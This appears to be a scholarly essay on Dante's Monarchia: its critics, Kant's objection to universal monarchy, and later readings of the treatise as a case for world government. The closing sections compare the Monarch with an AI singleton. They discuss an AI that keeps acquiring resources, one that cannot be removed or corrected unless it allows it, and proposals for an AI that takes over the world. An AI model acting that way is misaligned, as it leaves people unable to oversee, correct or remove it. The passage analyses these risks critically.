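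Lambertini points out that Vernani's argument jumps from a person to an office. It starts with Christ's personal virtue and ends with an office that gives any holder the required superiority. Vernani makes the opposite mistake when he criticises Dante for having no sufficiently virtuous candidate. Dante relies on the office, which is supposed to free its holder from cupidity simply because he has everything.

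Lambertini seems to be right about Dante's text. One could add that if an office can make up for a pope's failings, Vernani has to explain why it cannot do the same for an emperor's. But under this defence the Monarch's justice still depends on the claim that his office removes desire, which is the weakest part of I.11.

Dante did not think that being emperor made a man good. He counted Frederick II as a Roman emperor, yet in the *Inferno* he puts him in a burning tomb among the heretics. Ernst Kantorowicz, a historian of medieval kingship, attributed this to Frederick's indifference to the next life. Donatella Stocchi-Perucchio's chapter in Pontoriero and Veglia (2023), *E sarai meco sanza fine cive*, connects it instead with the way Frederick presented his own power. His law code of 1231 made the emperor the executor of Providence and the supreme judge, and a churchman's eulogy called him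 the sun in the firmament and gave him attributes of Christ. Stocchi-Perucchio argues that Dante also thought the Empire sacred and condemned Frederick for profaning it. Dante could still defend his claim that a world ruler would be just by saying that Frederick never had the whole world under him and so never lost his cupidity.

Maloyed and Sullivan (2018) conclude in *Dante's Monarchia as Political Satire* that Dante did not mean the argument in I.11 seriously, because personal virtue plays so small a part in it. In the *Convivio* Dante treats justice as a virtue that people acquire by habit, but in the *Monarchia* the Monarch needs no education in virtue, and no institution could stop him from taking a subject's livestock or children. Maloyed and Sullivan read Book I as a parody of papal writers such as Giles of Rome, who had argued that the pope was lord of all worldly goods.

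Maloyed and Sullivan's criticism of the argument is mostly fair, although charity is also a virtue, and the *Monarchia* gives the Monarch jurisdiction over everything rather than ownership of it. Their reading of the argument as parody is much less likely to be right. The *Convivio* contains the same argument about a prince who has everything, with no sign of a joke, in the same book as its account of the virtues. Vernani, a hostile contemporary, took the treatise seriously. Maloyed and Sullivan themselves read Book III as straightforward, and there Dante still relies on a world emperor to guide humankind to happiness.

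### If he rules badly

Dante sets some limits on the Monarch. He must serve the end for which he holds office, which III.16 describes as a life of freedom and peace on "this little plot of earth", and he cannot give parts of the Empire away. The *Convivio* also restricts him to actions that depend on the human will. He has full authority over laws on marriage, slavery, military service and succession. The age at which people can manage their own affairs depends partly on nature, so he has only partial authority over it. He has no authority over what is true. Dante can therefore reject Frederick II's definition of nobility as ancestral wealth and fine manners without disrespecting the Empire, and he can prefer Aristotle's definition of maturity to Nero's.

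The Monarch also owes the pope reverence, and Dante says the Monarch is subject to the pope "in certain matters" but does not list them. The pope presumably cannot dismiss the Monarch, since the Monarch's authority does not come from the pope.

The electors cannot dismiss the ruler either. They were the German princes who chose the king, but Dante says they do not deserve the name, because God alone elects and confirms. In his view they only announce God's choice, and when they disagree, it is because cupidity has blinded some or all of them. He does not explain how anyone else could tell which of them had seen correctly. This was a practical question in 1314, when rival groups of princes elected two kings.

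Dante's theory rules out the methods people had used to remove rulers. Pope Innocent IV declared Frederick II deposed in 1245, and the German princes deposed King Adolf in 1298, during Dante's lifetime. If neither pope nor princes give the Monarch his authority, it is hard to see how they could take it away. The kings under him cannot judge him, since the arbitration proof makes him the highest judge. Dante might say that an oppressor is no longer really a Monarch, but someone would have to decide when that had happened. John of Paris had let Church and king correct each other, but Dante leaves the Monarch's correction to God.

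God might correct an unjust monarch through a rebellion, since Dante takes victory in a fair trial by combat as God's judgement. A successful rebel could claim that he had fought for justice and only as a last resort. But an ambitious king could claim the same, and the Monarchy would then be much less secure than Dante wants.

### Kant on universal monarchy

Kant, by contrast, wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that possession of power "unavoidably corrupts the free judgement of reason". Eleven years earlier, he had argued that human beings need a master to stop them from misusing their freedom, but that any master will also be a human being who needs one. Dante thinks complete power solves this problem because it leaves the highest master with nothing more to want.

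Kant preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a universal monarchy formed when one power outgrows the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that "a soulless despotism" destroys "the seed of good" and finally decays into anarchy. Dante's scheme avoids part of this objection, because kings remain and peoples keep their own laws. But the objection does not require a single ruler. Fang explains that "universal monarchy" in the eighteenth century could mean any supreme power over other states.

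Scholars disagree about what Kant was warning against. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only the creation of a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein takes the remark as a rejection of colonialism. Fang replies that Kant believed most states had begun in violence, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic. Kant had also written in 1793 that states which had "grown too large" had become despotic more than once, which suggests he was worried about size as well. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think the danger is that a world state would erase the differences between peoples, but Fang answers that Kant did not base political unity on a shared culture. According to Ingeborg Maus, Kant was asking how large a democracy can be. Maus's reading is hard to reconcile with his view that a monarchy can govern lawfully and a democracy can be despotic.

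Fang's own explanation is that a world state would lack public criticism and outside competition, which both help people to reform a bad government. Its affairs would be so remote from most people's lives that they would stop paying attention, and a few intellectuals could not put enough pressure on the ruler by themselves. On competition, Kant wrote in 1786 that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be strong, and people do not produce wealth without freedom. In Dante's example of Castile and Aragon, the border may tempt the king of Castile to invade, but Kant's argument implies that it also gives him a reason not to ruin his own subjects, since that would leave him weaker than his neighbour.

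Kant called paternal government "the greatest despotism thinkable". Under such a government, subjects depend on the ruler's kindness and on his judgement of how they should be happy. Dante's emperor comes close to this description, since he loves his subjects and guides them to happiness by the teachings of philosophy. Dante would answer that the emperor's role is to let people live for their own sake, but his subjects have no way to make him do so.

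Fang's reading explains the despotism better than the other interpretations do, but its modern evidence is thin. That evidence is mainly a review which found that people participate less in politics in larger municipalities, and a large town is very different from a world state. The reading also does little to explain why the despotism should end in anarchy. Kant points to laws that weaken as government expands, but Fang treats the difficulty of governing a very large state as a product of Kant's limited historical experience, and thinks better technology could overcome it.

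## Readings as a case for world government and for an AI singleton

In 1527, more than two and a half centuries before Kant warned against universal monarchy, Mercurino Gattinara tried to get Dante's treatise printed in support of one. As grand chancellor, Gattinara was chief minister to Charles V, who had inherited Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and the Kingdom of Sicily before the German princes elected him emperor in 1519. Around 12 March, Gattinara wrote from Valladolid to Erasmus, then the most famous scholar in Europe, that he had just come across a little book by Dante and had heard that people who wanted to rule alone had suppressed it. He asked Erasmus to correct the copyists' mistakes and, if the contents deserved it, to give the book to a printer, because publication would serve the emperor's interests.

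According to *Empire and Medieval Simulacrum* (2011), Gattinara drew on Dante and other fourteenth-century writers when he claimed messianic status for Charles V. But he probably didn't get his idea of empire from *De Monarchia*. He became chancellor in 1518 and later told Erasmus that he had only sampled a few passages of the treatise.

Erasmus never published the book, and no reply from him survives. Riccardo (2022), in *The Reception of Dante’s Monarchia in the Reflections upon Universal Monarchy*, finds the likely reason in a letter Erasmus had written to the dukes of Saxony ten years earlier. In it, Erasmus granted that monarchy was the best form of government in principle, but he doubted that the world would be lucky enough to get a good monarch and did not think "the mind of one mortal man capable of such extensive rule". He added that the world would hardly miss such a ruler if Christian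 princes agreed among themselves to obey Christ.

### Humanity as one society

The French philosopher Claude Lefort (2020), in *Dante's Modernity*, credits Dante with being the first to imagine the whole human race as one political society. Aristotle's ideal city was small enough for its citizens to know one another, at least indirectly. In Dante's society, a shared jurisdiction makes fellow citizens of peoples who will never meet, who keep their own customs, and who need not become Christians.

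Lefort admires this idea but thinks that rulers have repeatedly used it to justify expansion. Two later writers claimed that their own nation acted for everyone. In Elizabethan England, the Protestant writer John Foxe quoted a passage of the *Monarchia* in a book that presented the queen as an heir of Constantine. In 1831 the historian Jules Michelet wrote that France's mission was to unite humanity, a task he thought Rome had attempted but failed to complete.

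The evidence that Dante influenced these claims is uneven. Foxe quotes him and Michelet discusses him, but Lefort admits that James Harrington's *Oceana* (1656), which promised the English republic a similar destiny, shows no sign of Dante's influence. Rulers who wanted an empire could also find support in Virgil and Roman law. Still, they did not have to distort Dante much, since he had himself given one people the right to govern the world, partly because it had won its wars.

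Michelet later turned against the argument that a ruler who has everything desires nothing. He wrote that people had built theories of monarchy on it ever since and had "hardly ever had anything but wars". Étienne de La Boétie had made a more radical objection in his sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. La Boétie argued that a master can be cruel whenever he likes, but has only two eyes and two hands and relies on other people to spy and fight for him. Those people, he wrote, can bring him down without a battle if they stop serving him. Lefort believes that La Boétie was answering Dante. This is possible, but the evidence is mostly that their arguments mirror each other and that both use the same line of Homer, which any educated reader of the time could have known.

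### Kelsen's judge

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen published his first book, on Dante's theory of the state, in 1905 while still a law student in Vienna. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) argue in *The Forgotten Beginnings of Kelsen as a Political and Legal Theorist* that the book anticipated his later work on international law.

Kelsen saw Dante's emperor above all as a judge. The emperor serves the Empire and holds an office created by law, so the law also binds him. Kelsen found in the treatise a right of the community to resist an emperor who blatantly neglected its good. This seems to go beyond Dante, who leaves a bad Monarch to God. Kelsen also thought Dante gave the state too many tasks by making it responsible for human culture as well as law.

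In *Peace Through Law* (1944), Kelsen proposed a permanent league of states, a court to settle their disputes and a police force to carry out its judgments. Baume and Ragazzoni compare the court to Dante's emperor. They also see a debt to Dante in Kelsen's view that national and international law form a single system, with international law on top.

Kelsen's proposals of 1944 resemble Dante's argument, but Dante's influence on them is harder to establish. Kelsen later called his book on Dante unoriginal student work. His proposals also drew on Kant and the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, and an international court had already sat at The Hague between the wars. Kelsen kept Dante's point that quarrelling states need a judge above them, but dropped the claim that the judge must be one man.

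### A federalist Dante?

In *Seven Long Centuries Ago, Dante Imagined the End of War* (2022), Tad Daley, an American advocate of world federation, credits Dante with perhaps the first systematic case that humanity could abolish war. Daley argues that people within a state live under enforceable laws but states do not, so states always have to prepare for the next war. He concludes that the remedy is enforceable law for the whole world. He also claims that Dante anticipated federalism and democracy.

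He is partly right about federalism, because Dante allows for local laws. But in a federation, a constitution protects the member states' powers, and Dante describes nothing that would stop the Monarch from taking those powers back.

The claim about democracy is much weaker. Daley relies on a phrase about leaders "raised to office by the consent of others". The phrase comes from I.5, where Dante is discussing the head of a village and adds that someone else may appoint him instead. In I.12 Dante lists democracy among the bad governments that a Monarch would correct. Even the Streit Council, which reprinted Daley's essay, acknowledges that using the treatise to support democratic internationalism seems surprising.

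David Swanson (2022), of the antiwar organisation World BEYOND War, rejected this kind of reading that August. He found no hint of respect for democracy or self-determination in the treatise. In his view, Dante praises monarchy and the Roman Empire, and asks readers to believe that only a dictator with total power can govern selflessly.

Swanson is right about the politics, but he is less fair to Dante on war. Dante permits trial by combat only after every other method has failed, but Swanson writes that Dante wants princes to fight rather than negotiate. Swanson also says Dante's only plan is to go and fight. Lefort is more accurate in saying that Dante does not explain how the emperor should recover his power, and writes as if people only had to recognise him. A world federalist can use Dante's argument for a common judge, but will have to look elsewhere for elections and limits on power.

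### What a singleton is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it would effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A world government is only one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine could be another, if nothing else was powerful enough to threaten it or frustrate its plans. Bostrom also includes a moral code without a ruler. If people who followed the code favoured one another, others might find it in their interest to join, until everyone did. Erasmus's Christian princes might therefore count as a singleton if they kept their agreement reliably enough. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent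 space colonies existed within its reach.

Dante's Monarchy does not neatly fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because a singleton must actually have power and the Monarch may, like Henry VII, have little more than the right to it. Even if every king obeyed the Monarch, the pope would remain independent of him and might turn his subjects against him.

In a discussion of artificial superintelligence, the literary scholar Mads Larsen compares Dante's *Divine Comedy* with the Swedish television series *Real Humans* (2012–14) and its British remake *Humans* (2015–18). He finds an argument for a global empire in all three, based on Dante's universalism in the poem and on algorithms in the two series. He argues that all three also present benign manipulation of people's minds as necessary for human flourishing. He warns that submitting to a machine could be far more dangerous than submitting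 to an imagined god.

Larsen's abstract does not mention the *Monarchia*, and its point about manipulation fits the treatise badly, because a ruler who covertly altered his subjects' judgement would take away the free will that Dante prizes.

A web search found no advocate or critic of an AI singleton who cites the *Monarchia*. Dante's argument therefore seems to resemble the case for a singleton without having influenced it, and the comparison that follows is new. The nearest thing to a link is a shared source, Aristotle's *Politics*. Dante used it, and Misaki Inoue's workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (January 2026) draws on it to classify possible AI futures.

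### Monarch and machine

Dante and Bostrom both start from the problems that arise when independent powers have no one above them. Dante is thinking of disputes, which a judge can settle, while Bostrom's main examples are failures of coordination, such as arms races. Two kings may arm against each other out of fear alone, with no disagreement about land or rights, so a judge would have nothing to decide. They need someone who can make both disarm and check that they have done so, which takes much more power than a court has.

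Erasmus doubted that one mortal mind could govern the whole world, but a superintelligent machine might be able to, since it would be neither mortal nor limited to one person's attention. This capacity could remove a protection for local self-government. Dante's Monarch has little choice but to leave petty cases to others, because no man could hear them all, but an AI perhaps could. Bostrom points out that a singleton might still contain many different societies, or might do little more than keep the peace, so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it. Local self-government would then depend on the machine's goals, because the machine would not be forced to delegate as Dante's Monarch is.

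The two rulers are also supposed to be good for different reasons. Dante relies on the office to remove the ruler's cupidity. An AI would have to get its benevolence from its designers, and power would only help it pursue whatever goals they had given it. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, originally proposed a "Friendly AI" that would take over the world, stop any dangerous rival and serve human values. This proposal is closer to Guido Vernani's demand for a ruler of exceptional virtue than to Dante's position.

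### Beyond the ocean

Dante argues that a Monarch who rules as far as the ocean has nothing left to want. This assumes that rulers want land, that there is a fixed amount of it, and that someone who has it all has no use for more. The voyages to America undermined the second assumption by showing that the ocean had only marked how far ships could usefully go. Charles V's emblem showed the Pillars of Hercules, at the western end of the Mediterranean, with the motto *plus oultre*, "further beyond". Lefort explains that the emblem signified an empire larger than Rome's.

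For an AI, the third assumption could fail as well. Suppose its goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible. Every extra computer lets it prove more, and every extra source of energy lets it run more computers, so more resources would always be useful to it. If it ruled the whole Earth, it would still have reason to want the rest of the solar system, just as Dante's king of Castile could still want Aragon.

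Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal leaving Earth could only ever reach a limited part of the universe, called the light cone. Palladium quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2019 that his company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The edge of the light cone would limit an AI's expansion as the ocean limits the realm of Dante's monarch, but the AI could go on expanding towards it for billions of years.

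A modest goal would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prevent war, and each time it doubles its satellites it halves the chance of missing a secret weapons programme. The chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 and then to 0.25, but never to zero. The AI always has a reason to build more satellites unless its designers have told it what level of risk is acceptable or given it other goals that count against building them.

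An AI could want more resources without cupidity, though. If it used material from uninhabited asteroids to cure diseases, it would harm nobody, and Dante would presumably call its motive charity. The danger arises when people are living on something the AI could use and its goals give them too little weight. Dante needs a satisfied ruler, while an AI's designers need a system that either wants the right things or knows when it has enough. If they fail at both, geographic limits will not stop it from seeking more.

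### Right, removal and duration

Dante spends two of his three books on the Monarch's right to rule. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires no such right, and covers a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship. A company or government that built a benevolent AI singleton would still have to explain who had authorised it. It could answer that the machine would work for everyone's good, but any conqueror can make that claim, and Dante made it about the Roman conquests.

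An AI singleton would also be harder to remove than a Monarch. A human ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and informers, so La Boétie's advice to stop serving him could work. A machine that ran its own factories and weapons would not need people to serve it. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any internal threat, so people could overthrow or correct it only if it let them. AI researchers call this willingness to accept correction "corrigibility", and the singleton's designers would have to build it in before the machine became too powerful to change.

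A bad Monarch eventually dies, but Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every challenge. Palladium argues that no singleton could hold together that long, because its original values would lose their meaning as it changed the world and, with no outside enemy, its parts would begin to compete for power. Kant similarly predicted that a universal despotism would decay into anarchy.

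Palladium's evidence comes largely from human minds and governments, which may be poor guides to a machine. Ministries compete partly because the people in them have their own careers and ambitions, whereas copies of one AI might all have the same goals. The essay also appeals to mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems. These limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but a system that cannot prove it will stay united may stay united anyway. Even if Palladium is right that a singleton would break up, a bad one could do a great deal of harm first.

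### One AI or many

The case for a single benevolent AI is largely a case for peace, as Dante's was. Ben Zweibelson (2023), writing about military affairs, suggests that an AI singleton could free humanity from war but might also set off a catastrophic new one. The online essay *lev ai athan* describes a proposal in which the first group to build human-level AI uses its lead to stop anyone else from deploying the technology dangerously. It likens this guardian to Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who keeps the peace through a monopoly on violence. But rivals might attack before the monopoly was complete, especially if they doubted that the guardian would be benevolent towards them.

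Bostrom objects that under a singleton, a single failure could ruin everyone. When one state ruins itself, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Under a bad singleton, these remedies would be missing because there would be no independent states outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies to reduce this danger, but that safeguard depends on the singleton already being good.

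Inoue sees similar stakes. Inoue classes a single AI with Aristotle's good monarchy if it is "aligned", meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare, and with tyranny if it is not. Competing AIs controlled by a few states or companies would probably form an oligarchy. Inoue prefers an "ecosystem" in which many AIs, people and institutions depend on one another, and compares this to Aristotle's polity, the good form of rule by the many.

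Inoue reasons that even a selfish AI would protect a network it needed. This is a better safeguard than Dante's because it does not require a ruler free of desire. But it works only while AIs and people need each other. Once AIs could maintain their own power stations and chip factories, they might still need one another but no longer need people. Inoue also accepts that the network could fail if its members put short-term gains first or used up shared resources, the kinds of problem that make a singleton attractive.
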